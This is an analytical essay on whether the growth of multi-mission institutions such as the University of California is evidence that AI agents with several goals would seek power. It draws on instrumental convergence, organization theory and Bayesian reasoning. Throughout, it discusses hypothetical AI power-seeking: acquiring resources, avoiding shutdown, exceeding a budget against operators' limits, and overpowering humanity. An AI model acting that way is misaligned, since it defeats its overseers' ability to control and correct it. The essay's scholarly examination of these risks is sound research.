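# Why organizational growth is weak evidence about power-seeking in AI agents with several goals

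## What the inference from organizations to AI agents claims

Universities, city governments and large charities usually have several missions, and many of them grow over the years. Some people take this growth as a sign that an artificial intelligence (AI) agent with several goals would gather money, computing power and influence, because those things help with almost any goal. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts with little step-by-step direction from a person. The behavior they worry about is usually called power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, influence or protection from shutdown beyond what the assigned task needs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives acquiring resources, proliferating and avoiding shutdown as examples.

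A mission-plural organization has a formal mandate to serve several purposes. A plural-goal agent pursues several final goals, which it values for their own sake, and limits how much it will sacrifice any of them to maximize another. The argument relies on the similarity between the two.

The University of California is mission-plural by its own account, with teaching, research, health care and public service as its missions. Its revenue was $60.7 billion in 2024–25, about double the $31 billion of ten years earlier, according to its *Accountability Report 2026* (2026). The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the California legislature's fiscal adviser, puts the university's budget for the following year at $61.6 billion, more than the combined budgets of the state's two other public higher education systems. The university's *Accountability Report 2015* (2015) shows earlier growth, with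 total spending up by about 50 percent in a decade, after inflation, and enrollment up by nearly 60 percent since 1990–91. The revenue totals in the two reports do not match, so it is safer to compare the two decades than to join them into one curve. Organizational growth can mean a rise in budget, staff, assets or legal remit. These figures measure revenue and spending, with enrollment as a rough gauge of workload.

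From cases like this the inference runs:

1. The organization has several goals.
2. It grew, and kept growing for decades.
3. It grew because resources serve all of its goals.
4. An AI agent with several goals would find resources useful for all of them too, and so would seek them.

The financial accounts establish steps 1 and 2. They cannot establish step 3, because a budget line records how much money came in and from whom, but not why anyone wanted it. Step 4 then applies a conclusion about an institution, which is made up of people and answers to a charter and a legislature, to software whose habits come from training selection. In this process, training strengthens whatever behavior scored well and weakens the rest.

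None of that makes the conclusion false. There is a separate argument for it that needs no universities at all.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including power, and would therefore pursue them. In the best-known statement of the thesis, *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. One is staying in existence, because an agent that no longer runs cannot work toward any goal, even if it places no value on its own survival. The others on his list are keeping its present goals, improving its own reasoning, getting better technology and acquiring resources.

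His argument that agents would seek resources depends on how many uses resources have. With good enough technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into faster computation, backup systems, defenses or whatever else would help it reach its goal. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly, provided it gave up nothing to get the resources and had nothing better to do.

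Bostrom's observations about people make it harder to use organizations as a precedent for AI agents. He notes that people gather far more than they need to live, but that much of this comes from social concerns such as status, mates, friends and influence. People also seek resources for comfort and, perhaps less commonly, for altruistic aims. An artificial agent need not have any of these motives. He also warns against concluding that an agent without social competition would stop at a modest level, because resources would still be useful to it. His thesis therefore rests on the usefulness of resources, and the human record does little to support or undermine it.

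He also limits the claim. Expansion may often not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to acquire resources or turn them into something useful. The same may be true of agents competing with others of similar power. Universities and city governments more or less face both conditions.

### Three claims, and a bank robbery

Bostrom's statement infers what an agent will do from what would help it. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this inference needs its own argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would make an agent's final goal more likely to be realized, for many goals and in many situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them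 so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

He uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he may bend these scruples from time to time, but he would not abandon them even for a great gain. In the example, he has no fear of getting caught and the money is still useful, so only his other goals give him a reason not to rob the bank.

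The inference from organizations expects an agent with several goals to acquire more, because each added goal gives it another use for money. But an added goal may also give the agent a reason not to seize money, if doing so would damage something it cares about. This is a serious problem for the inference, because which effect is larger depends on what the goals are. An agent that wanted paperclips, staples and envelopes in fair proportion, for example, would have several goals, but none of them would give it a reason not to steal money.

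Thorstad describes two ways in which an agent's values could go wrong badly enough to matter. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so much that achievable progress on that goal outweighs the harm. By definition, a plural-goal agent does not let one of its goals swamp the rest, but it could still give some concern far too little weight, or none. Thorstad contends only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which leaves open whether some agents would pursue their goals that way.

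The University's growth adds little to any of the three claims. It is already common ground that money is useful and that people pursue it in moderation (Thorstad writes that he very much hopes to be paid monthly). Doubling revenue in ten years is also far from an attempt at total control. At most, the growth is evidence for a modest form of Goal Pursuit, and only if the University sought the money for the reason given in step 3.

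### What counts as power

Revenue is also a poor measure of power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes or, more exactly, of probabilities over outcomes. By that definition, a gift restricted to one purpose increases an organization's budget but adds very little to the power of the people who run it. The University of California reports that it received $3.2 billion in gifts in 2024–25 and that donors restricted the use of 98 percent of that money.

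Tarsney's model is a decision tree in which the agent's choices alternate with chance events until the agent reaches a final outcome. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of gambles that it could bring about through its remaining choices. To represent ignorance of what the agent wants, Tarsney draws its preferences at random, favoring no outcome in advance. He also assumes that it always picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The model supports Bostrom to this extent: if one position offers every gamble that another offers, and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the first position than the second.

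Real choices rarely fit this pattern, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict, for every pair, which position an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His construction works with three or more outcomes and is easy to follow with four. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of one third each. The other position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the rest.

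An agent that is content with three of the four outcomes and wants only to avoid the fourth, a disaster, will want the power to strike out an outcome. Striking out the disaster guarantees it a good result, while raising the probability of a favorite gives it five chances in six. If an agent cares about only one of the outcomes, it will want the power to raise that outcome's probability, since this gives it a one-half chance of success instead of one third. We therefore can't tell which position an agent would consider stronger without knowing something about its goals.

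Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents of the kind he models would find that tempting, unless their prospects without it were already very good or the downsides of trying were very large. In a world of many competing powers, where no agent has a realistic chance of such power, he thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do. Universities and city governments have always existed in that kind of world, so their history provides no evidence about the case in which the theory is most predictive. A multi-agent system, in which several AI agents work together, divide tasks or compete, might be closer to the organizational case, depending on whether any one agent, or the group acting as one, could come to dominate.

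### Wanting resources and being given them

An organization can grow for three different reasons, which growth figures don't distinguish. The people in charge may want resources as a means to the organization's missions, which is the claim in step 3. They may want resources for themselves, as pay, staff or standing. Or other people may provide the resources because they want more of the service.

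Economists have long studied the desire for resources of one's own as part of the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acts on another's behalf, has different interests and knows things the other cannot observe. Managerial discretion is the freedom a manager then has to spend resources as he or she likes, because overseers cannot check.

Demand explains much of the University of California's growth. Medical centers brought in over half of the ten-year increase in revenue, largely from patient fees and public insurance, and their share of total revenue rose from 33 to 42 percent. Enrollment grew faster than funding for teaching, so core spending per student, adjusted for inflation, fell from $27,100 in 2015–16 to an estimated $22,770 in 2024–25. That decline would be surprising if the university were intent on accumulating resources.

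Demand doesn't fully explain the University of California's growth either. Douglass, a higher-education researcher at Berkeley, points out that the state constitution gives the University enough autonomy to decide how many students it enrolls, so it had some freedom not to grow. And in 2024, whatever its motive, UC Irvine Health expanded by buying four community hospitals.

New York City's budget also grew for mixed reasons. It rose from $72.8 billion in fiscal year 2014 to $92.0 billion five years later, or 4.8 percent a year, while inflation was 1.3 percent. The Citizens Budget Commission's *Peeking Behind the Curtain* attributes the growth to the choices of city leaders, mandates from other levels of government and sometimes the courts, and higher prices for what the city buys. Spending more because a court ordered it is not evidence of power-seeking.

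An AI agent can gain resources without seeking them, as when customers send a coding agent twice the work and its operator gives it twice the computers. If an agent wants resources for their own sake, something in its training must have produced that, and a manager's desire for a larger department is not evidence about whether it did. Bostrom's thesis is about an agent that seeks resources as a means to its goals. Seeking resources this way becomes power-seeking when the agent tries to get more than its task needs.

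### How far the growth should move anyone's opinion

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation counts for or against a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio far above one means the observation is strong evidence for the hypothesis, while a ratio close to one means that even a striking observation should barely change our opinion.

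The hypothesis is that organizations with several goals gather resources because resources serve all of those goals. If so, a university should grow. But it should also grow if the state's population and the price of medical care are rising, or if its managers like large budgets and nobody can check them. Survivorship bias could also produce the appearance of growth. If growth helps organizations last and observers see only the ones that lasted, those organizations will look expansive whatever the people inside them wanted.

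Better evidence would be something that is probable if the hypothesis is true and improbable if it is false. If a legislature added a mission to an agency while demand and oversight stayed the same, and the agency then sought much more than the new mission needed, that would be stronger evidence than another decade of rising revenue. It would also be stronger evidence if an experimenter gave an AI agent a second goal and the agent began to take resources that neither goal required. Even a comparison with single-mission organizations would help. If water utilities and fire departments grow as readily as universities do, the number of goals probably has little to do with growth.

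## The case that growing organizations are a precedent for AI

Growth figures can't show why an organization grew, so treating organizations as a precedent for AI agents requires finding a cause of growth in their missions. Organization theory suggests two possible causes, and there is also a good reason to look at organizations at all.

Organizations are the only existing goal-directed systems that are larger than a person and have no body, so they do not get hungry or compete for mates. Bostrom warned that people accumulate things largely from social motives that an artificial agent may lack, and an organization, considered apart from its staff, lacks them too. Much of what it does follows rules of thumb and standard procedures that outlast the people who wrote them. Organizations also have very different aims, as a hospital, a church, a port authority and an oil company do, yet most would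 welcome a larger budget. If systems with such different aims settle on the same means, that looks like instrumental convergence.

This version of the precedent doesn't require a university to resemble software in detail, but it depends heavily on the phrase "considered apart from its staff", and nobody has ever seen an organization act without people.

### Controlling the people one depends on

The first candidate is resource dependence theory, whose classic statement is Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Every organization needs things it can't produce. A supplier, funder or customer has power over an organization if it controls something the organization values and can't get elsewhere. Two organizations can have this power over each other. General Motors relied on Fisher Body for car bodies it couldn't easily buy in volume from anyone else, while Fisher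 relied on General Motors as its main customer.

Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, summarize the theory as advice for top managers, who should choose the least constraining arrangement that reduces uncertainty and dependence and leaves them the most autonomy. Often that means finding a second supplier. Growing large can help too, particularly if a company becomes so big that a government won't let it fail. Joining a trade association, forming a joint venture, or giving the supplier a board seat constrains the organization more. The most constraining option is to buy the other party outright.

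Pfeffer and Salancik explained mergers as a way for firms to manage their dependence on others. Buying a supplier gives a firm control over an exchange it can't do without, and buying a competitor gives it more power in its dealings with everyone else. Moving into an unrelated business makes it less dependent on whoever dominates its original business. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Hillman, Withers and Collins, 2009) also lists political action and changes of executive among the ways Pfeffer and Salancik's book gives for managing dependence.

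None of this depends on the organization's mission. A clinic that relies on one insurer and a university that relies on one legislature have much the same problem, and the theory predicts that they will try much the same remedies. The precedent relies on this similarity across missions. But the theory is less helpful about organizations with several missions. They often have several sources of money, so no single funder can cut them off entirely. And if diversification is a way out of dependence, some organizations will have taken on extra missions because they wanted autonomy. In these cases the causation runs opposite to what the inference about AI agents requires, which is that having several goals produces a desire for control.

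The evidence for the theory's basic prediction is decent. In *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, Drees and Heugens statistically combined 147 tests of it, or 157 in the version published in 2013. Organizations that depended on others for resources formed more alliances, joint ventures, mergers and similar arrangements, and these arrangements were associated with greater autonomy. The most suggestive result is that when the United States adopted guidelines on mergers between competitors, firms moved to alliances and joint ventures, which the law regulated less. They seem to have wanted control and to have used whatever means remained open. Someone worried about AI agents would expect something similar when a developer blocks one route to resources.

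However, an alliance does not add to an organization's staff or legal remit. The theory predicts attempts at control, and growth is only one form they can take.

Pfeffer and Salancik's own data also described industries rather than individual firms. Davis and Cobb point out that a pattern across groups may not hold for their members. In a classic example, American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were on average less literate than natives. The 1978 book reported that competitors shared directors more often in concentrated industries, but the Clayton Act had banned this in 1914, and Davis and Cobb find no true cases among individual firms. The error probably arose because the statistics counted drug companies, soap makers and paint manufacturers as one industry.

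Later history is harder to reconcile with the idea that organizations generally seek growth. American firms that diversified in the 1960s and 1970s were likely to face a takeover in the 1980s, and sometimes a breakup. Davis and Cobb say this happened to nearly a third of the 1980 Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies. By the 1990s, layoffs, spinoffs and outsourcing had replaced growth and diversification as the dominant strategies. Resources were no less useful in 1995 than in 1970, but diversifying had become dangerous for firms.

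An organization may also want control without being able to get it. Among American public companies between 1985 and 2000, mergers across industries were more common where the two sides depended on each other and less common where one side had much more power. So the organizations with the most reason to absorb those that controlled them were often in a poor position to do it. An AI agent that relies on its developer for hardware, electricity and permission to run would be an extreme case of this imbalance. It might have a strong reason to want independence but very little to bargain with.

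### Paying to avoid a choice

The second theory relies partly on organizations having several goals. Richard Cyert and James March set it out in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They belonged to the Carnegie School, a group of scholars who wanted to describe how organizations make decisions with limited information and limited ability to calculate. As Augier (2009) explains in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*, one difficulty for such decision makers is that they may have several goals with no common measure.

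Cyert and March treated the firm as a coalition. In their view, only individual people have goals, so the firm's objective is a bargain that managers, workers and shareholders keep renegotiating. Spare resources, which they called organizational slack, make the bargaining easier. Pitelis (2007), in *A Note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*, describes slack as the difference between what the coalition receives and what it needs to maintain the organization. Slack tends to come with success, and it lets one group get money for a favorite project that the others would have blocked in a lean year.

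Suppose a small college runs courses, a research institute and a public clinic on $100 million a year. The teachers will accept no less than $50 million, the researchers $35 million and the clinic's staff $25 million. These minimums add up to $110 million, so at least one group must get less than it demands, and the college has no agreed way to decide whose work matters least. If revenue rises to $112 million, the college can meet all three minimums without making that decision.

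| Millions of dollars | Minimum | One way to split $100 million | With $112 million | Minimum after a 5 percent rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 50 | 50 | 50 | 52.5 |
| Research | 35 | 35 | 35 | 36.75 |
| Clinic | 25 | 15 | 25 | 26.25 |
| Slack | – | 0 | 2 | – |
| Total | 110 | 100 | 112 | 115.5 |

A college that only taught could also be $10 million short, so the shortage alone doesn't show that plurality matters. Suppose cutting the least useful $10 million of work would do 4 units of harm, by the college's own estimate. To get the money, a college with one mission would accept anything less harmful than that, such as a donor's tiresome conditions. In the coalition, the same cut would also start a fight, with resignations and months of lost work, which would do another 3 units of harm. The coalition would therefore accept conditions that do up to 7 units of harm for the same $10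 million, and the 3 units that plurality adds all come from the fight.

The college will keep growing only if the groups' minimums also rise. Groups that want only their minimum will stop asking once they have it, so the college will stop growing at $110 million. If each group gets used to its budget and then wants 5 percent more, the college needs $115.5 million and is again short, by $3.5 million. The Carnegie School gave a role to aspiration levels, the standards by which people judge whether a result is good enough, but how fast a department's aspirations rise is an empirical question.

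This example also goes further than the passages on slack that Pitelis quotes, which describe what slack does once it exists. It is plausible that a coalition would seek extra money to avoid a quarrel, but it could also avoid one without extra money. Cyert and March observed that firms often attend to their goals in turn, so the researchers could have their new building this year and the clinic could have its own next year.

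The theory has also been hard to confirm. It implied that struggling firms would innovate more than successful ones, because problems set off a search for solutions. The evidence available at the time did not support this, and Cyert and March used slack to explain why successful firms innovate too. If both shortage and plenty can lead to new ventures, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981) notes that writers had credited slack with effects such as reducing conflict between goals, usually without trying to measure it. Pitelis still considered the difficulty of measuring such concepts a critical limitation.

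Pitelis compares the book with Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), which explains growth more simply. A firm always has some unused capacity, partly because many resources come only in whole units and staff learn to work faster. The firm has already paid for this capacity, so using it costs almost nothing, and managers look for new uses for it.

Penrose's theory includes no conflict inside the firm, so it would apply more easily to a single AI agent. It needs a motive for using spare capacity, which for her firms was long-term profit. A single goal provides such a motive as well as several would. She also thought that a firm could grow only as fast as its supply of experienced managers allowed, since it could not buy their knowledge of the firm on the open market. Software that a developer can copy may not face that limit.

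### Corporations as a reason for calm

People also compare AI with organizations to argue that AI is less dangerous than it seems. Grace (2022) makes this argument using corporations in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

Grace applies the usual argument for risk from advanced AI to corporations. In this version, corporations are likely to pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Their goals are likely to be bad, since most goals give a reason to control everything and nobody has a procedure for giving a corporation exactly the goals they intend. For example, a company that aims only to maximize revenue might do well for a while and then use its influence in ways that blatantly harm society. Corporations can also do things far beyond any individual's abilities. The argument therefore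 implies that corporations will take control of the future from people. Hardly anyone expects that, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

Grace does not deny that corporations seek power. She describes a world where the parallel holds, and says it is something like the present one. Corporations in that world seek power and cause problems, but people and other organizations can keep these problems under control. Anyone who cites corporations as a precedent for power-seeking in AI therefore also has to consider how well those problems have been controlled. Grace's argument doesn't need separate evidence that corporations seek power, and she offers none, so her concession adds little to the case that they do.

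Corporations are also an awkward example of agents with several goals, because many have one main goal, profit. If they seek power as readily as universities do, the number of goals can't explain why. Governments might be a better comparison, because they are responsible for many different things and the largest are more powerful than any corporation. Their record is less reassuring, since some have seized great power with disastrous results and some have built nuclear arsenals. Corporations may have stayed manageable partly because governments have authority over them.

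Grace accepts that corporations may differ from AI in ways that explain why they haven't destroyed the world. They consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent, and they may not be intelligent or coherent enough to do so. If so, she says, the argument about AI should mention these differences.

Defenders of the argument can point to differences between corporations and AI systems. A corporation employs a small part of humanity, its members only partly share its aims, and coordinating them is difficult, so it has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else combined. AI systems may not face the same limits, and developers have strong incentives to keep making them more capable. If AI systems eventually become able to overpower humanity, the fact that people have controlled corporations will offer little reassurance.

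That is a good answer to Grace, but it defends the concern about AI by stressing how different AI systems could be from corporations, which makes corporations less useful as a precedent. Someone could still argue that AI agents will want the same things as corporations and differ only in what they can get, but they would need a reason to expect the same wants when so much else is different.

Another possible reason is the difficulty of the task. If a system can reliably do something that humanity has failed to do, it must find methods that nobody has used. Many of those methods may involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. This argument applies equally to an agent with a single goal. On this view, an agent with four easy goals is less worrying than an agent with one extremely hard goal.

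Grace doubts that useful systems must search for new methods in this way. She imagines a machine made of a huge number of if-then rules that reliably tidies a house but doesn't tend to look for new ways to tidy it. An organization that runs on standard procedures may sometimes be more like that machine than like a determined planner.

### How consistently corporations seek power

If corporations gather resources because resources help with their goals, the same reasoning should lead them to do other things on Bostrom's list, such as protect their existence, preserve their goals and improve their own thinking. Corporations do some of these things some of the time. Some fight hard to survive, but others have executives who are too lazy to respond to a competitor. Very few make much effort to improve how they reason. For example, hardly any have set up an internal prediction market, where employees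 bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. This may be because the answers tend to embarrass overconfident managers.

Much of this inconsistency comes from the people inside the organization. Suppose a company would profit from the murder of a rival's chief executive. The people who arranged it would risk prison, while much of the profit would go to others. Directors and employees also have consciences, and lives outside the company, and few would do whatever it took to keep it going. The company also has to deal with governments, trading partners and rivals whose people think as fast as its own.

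Corporations also outperform individuals by much more at some tasks than at others. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can divide the work. Strategy is harder to divide. If a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it probably would not have played far above the level of its strongest player. A company's strategy is often worse than the one its smartest employee would choose.

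Many corporations pursue money, but few work on their own reasoning. One explanation is that something specific to growth, such as customer demand or managers' ambitions, makes corporations expand. The other is that corporations reason rather poorly, so they notice that money is useful but miss the less obvious strategies. A more capable AI agent would then miss fewer of them. The record is compatible with both explanations. But anyone who prefers the second is relying on Bostrom's theory to predict what a better reasoner would do, and the example of corporations doesn't add much to the argument.

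### What a single agent would need

Cyert and March's is the only one of these explanations in which having several goals itself creates demand for resources. If an AI agent controlled the college's $100 million and had a rate at which it would trade teaching against research and health care, it could move money among them until the last dollar did as much good in each. The 3 units of harm from the fight would disappear, because there would be nobody to resign. The agent might still want more money for Bostrom's reason, but no more than an agent with one goal and equally good uses for the money would.

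An agent that treats the minimums as fixed, however, could afford any one of them with $100 million but not all three, so having several goals gives it a reason to look for another $10 million. A plural-goal agent could protect each of its goals either through a trading rate that gets steeper or through fixed minimums, so we can't tell from the definition alone whether the mechanism applies.

Even with fixed minimums, the agent might simply report that the budget can't cover them. For the mechanism to produce power-seeking, the agent would have to prefer getting more money to making that report, even though its task was to work within the budget. It would also have to care so little about the operator's limits that they didn't stop it, whereas Thorstad's other values stop him from robbing a bank. And its minimums would have to keep rising, or it would stop seeking more money once it had $110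 million. Departments ask for more partly because people get used to what they have, but it isn't obvious what would make an agent's minimums rise. Training might favor influence-seeking patterns for some other reason, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested, but that wouldn't require several goals.

Slack may also depend on separate people in another way. Friedberg, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, interprets slack as partly hidden reserves that give members some freedom from management. A single agent that can see its whole budget has nobody inside it to hide money from. But if three agents ran the courses, the institute and the clinic, each instructed to defend its own minimum, the college would again have a coalition, and extra money would again save the agents from deciding who goes short.

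## The case that the growth has other causes

A college may grow because it needs more money to avoid choosing among its departments, or because the population of its town has doubled. Ambitious officials and weak oversight can also make organizations grow, and survivorship bias can make growth seem more common than it is. If growth would be common even when having several goals creates no drive for resources, then an organization's growth is weak evidence that the drive exists.

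### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose an organization with several missions has a probability c of growing over ten years from other causes alone. The hypothesis is that there is also a plural-goal mechanism, in which having several goals makes an organization seek resources and sometimes get them. If the mechanism is real, suppose it adds an independent 0.5 chance of growth. All the numbers in this section are invented to show how the reasoning works.

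If c is 0.1 and the mechanism is real, the organization stays the same size only when both the other causes and the mechanism fail to make it grow. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the probability of growth is 0.55. Computer scientists call this rule for combining independent causes a noisy-or. The University of Washington lecture slide *NOISY-OR* illustrates it with an alarm that either an earthquake or a burglary can set off.

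The likelihood ratio is 0.55 divided by 0.1, or 5.5. Someone who gave the mechanism even odds beforehand should now give it odds of 5.5 to 1, or about 85 percent. If c is 0.8 instead, the probability of growth is 0.9 with the mechanism and 0.8 without it. The ratio is then only 1.125, and the same person should move from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

| Chance of growth from other causes alone (c) | Chance of growth if the mechanism is also real | Likelihood ratio | A 50 percent belief rises to |
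|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 85 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 60 percent |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.125 | 53 percent |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 1.03 | 51 percent |

The strength of the mechanism has a limited effect. Even if it guaranteed growth, the ratio with c at 0.8 would be 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25, which would raise belief to about 56 percent. The ratio can't be higher at that value of c, because a probability can't exceed 1. This limit also holds if the causes strengthen each other, as they might if an ambitious manager could raise money more easily by citing several missions.

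An organization that fails to grow is more informative than one that grows. With c at 0.8, the probability that an organization fails to grow is 0.1 if the mechanism is real and 0.2 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore one half, which lowers a 50 percent belief in the mechanism to 33 percent. It takes about six growing organizations to offset one that didn't grow.

### Adding up weak cases

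Someone could reply that many organizations grow. If each one multiplies the odds by 1.125, twenty multiply them by about 10.5, which raises a 50 percent belief to 91 percent. Botting (2018), in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, accepts that further analogues seem to add force to an argument.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if somebody picked the twenty organizations without knowing whether they had grown, and all twenty turned out to have grown. With c at 0.8, about sixteen of the twenty should grow if there is no mechanism and about eighteen if there is. A sample in which eighteen grew and two did not gives a ratio of only about 2.1, because each organization that did not grow halves the odds.

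Someone who collects twenty examples of organizations because they grew learns nothing about why they grew, since twenty such examples would be easy to find whether or not power-seeking caused the growth. *Breaking the Law! (of likelihood)* (2014) makes a related criticism of likelihood ratios, which is that a researcher who keeps searching can easily find a rival hypothesis that makes the data look much more likely.

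The type of organization also matters. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, warns against drawing lessons from corporations alone.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes the cases are independent. If twenty university hospitals grew because medical prices rose across the country, they are closer to one observation than to twenty.

### Why a larger sample doesn't settle it

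Suppose a survey avoids these mistakes and finds that 90 percent of organizations with several missions grew. The mechanism predicts this result if c is 0.8, but we should expect the same result without the mechanism if c is 0.9. Surveying more organizations wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Economists call this an identification problem. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), Tjalling Koopmans divided inference into two steps. A researcher first infers the probability distribution that the observations came from, and then infers the behavior that produced that distribution. A survey of a million organizations would nearly complete the first step by showing that the growth rate is 90 percent, but it would not make the second step any easier.

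In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, Manski (1992) considers this the core problem of those fields. He argues that larger samples let researchers sharpen the inferences they already make, but that new kinds of inference need either new knowledge about the population or data on different features of it.

Suppose c is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9. If all twenty organizations grew, the likelihood ratio is about 3.6 instead of 10.5, because a high value of c would also explain the growth. If a very large sample shows 90 percent growth, the ratio approaches 1, because each hypothesis has one value of c that predicts that rate. The person who started with a 50 percent belief would then still be at 50 percent.

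This problem affects sceptics too. They can't say the ratio is 1.125 unless they know c is 0.8, and growth figures don't show that either. Some philosophers and statisticians would refuse to do the calculation at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, likelihoodists hold that evidence should be weighed only where the likelihoods are completely objective.

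Manski stresses that researchers can often use data to put bounds on a quantity they can't determine exactly. If only 30 percent of organizations with several missions had grown, we could reject a mechanism that gives each of them an independent 0.5 chance of growing, because under that mechanism at least half should have grown. But a high growth rate can't confirm the mechanism.

One way to estimate c is to look at organizations with one mission. If 80 percent of them grew, compared with 90 percent of organizations with several missions, that would be evidence for the mechanism, provided the other causes of growth were equally strong in both groups. But organizations with several missions may also be larger, or more often in growing cities, and these confounders might explain the extra growth.

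The usual remedy is to compare like with like, for example large organizations with large organizations. But if every organization with several missions is large and every one with a single mission is small, there are no large single-mission organizations to compare with. Manski shows that when two factors vary together like this, researchers can separate their effects only by assuming something about the overall shape of their relationship to the outcome.

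### What another cause doesn't rule out

Growth is weak evidence for the mechanism, but it isn't evidence against it. Belief rises in every row of the table, even if only by a point or so. Even if c were 1, so that every organization grew regardless, growth would leave belief at 50 percent.

Finding another cause for the growth can weaken the evidence for power-seeking without making power-seeking less likely than it seemed before the growth. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an island where three kinds of mosquito carry the same fever. A patient who catches the fever should think it more likely that each kind has bitten her. If a test then shows a bite from one kind, she should think bites from the other two less likely, because the first bite explains the fever. If such a bite always causes fever, the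 probability of the other bites returns to what it was before she fell ill, but goes no lower.

Suppose an auditor shows that patient fees alone were enough to make a university grow. The growth is then no evidence for the plural-goal mechanism, and someone who started out 50 percent confident in the mechanism should return to 50 percent. Going lower would require an observation that is less likely if the mechanism is real, such as an organization with several missions that had every opportunity to grow and didn't. People also make the opposite mistake. Cruz and colleagues note that people lower their estimates when they learn of another cause, but by less than they should, so some readers of the auditor's report will probably still give the mechanism too much credit.

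Several causes can also act at once. If the mechanism is real and c is 0.8, about 90 of every 100 organizations will grow. Of these, 40 will grow because of both the mechanism and some other cause, 40 because of another cause alone, and 10 because of the mechanism alone. An auditor who looked for another cause would correctly find one in 80 of the 90, but would miss the mechanism in 40 of those 80 if they stopped there.

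Finding one cause usually makes another less likely, but it can also make it more likely, as Wellman and Henrion (1993) point out in *Explaining 'explaining away'*. On the island, two kinds of mosquito might bite rarely but nearly always together, so a bite from one would be a sign of a bite from the other. If loose oversight and pressure from competing goals tend to occur in the same organizations, evidence of loose oversight might make it more likely that the mechanism was at work too.

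### From organizations to AI agents

The calculation so far has been about organizations, so a conclusion about AI agents also requires an argument that what is true of organizations is true of AI agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), such an argument starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that, because one has a further feature, the other probably has that feature or something like it. Here the known similarity is that both have several goals, and the further feature is a drive for resources that comes from having several goals.

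Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument like this, because some of them are irrelevant. "Has the same color as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two better tests. First, the known likeness must be clearly connected to the further feature in the familiar case. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it.

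The growth figures don't identify a connection between having several goals and wanting resources, which makes it hard for the precedent to meet Bartha's demand for a clear connection. Requiring a proven cause would be too strict, though. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning as it attracted the laboratory kind. He didn't know of any cause linking the twelve properties to attraction by pointed metal, but they reliably went together. A defender of the precedent would need to show at least a similarly reliable pattern, in which organizations with several missions seek more resources than similar organizations with one.

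Whether there is a critical difference between a college and a single AI agent depends on why having several goals makes the college seek money. Physicists once modeled heat conduction on the flow of fluids. The philosopher Mary Hesse argued that this analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat can be created and destroyed, because a constant amount of fluid was central to the theory of fluids. If a college with several goals seeks money only because its researchers might resign, then it is a critical difference that a single AI agent has no one who could resign, but this doesn't matter if the college seeks money simply because money serves every goal.

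Organizational data can't show which of these accounts is right for AI agents. One theory is that anything with several goals will seek resources, and another is that only groups of people with several goals will. Both theories predict the same thing for every university and city government, since all of them are groups of people. Manski explains that when researchers extend a theory beyond the range of their data, no test on those data can reveal that it fails there. They can judge which theory is more plausible or collect data where the theories make different predictions, which here means studying AI agents.

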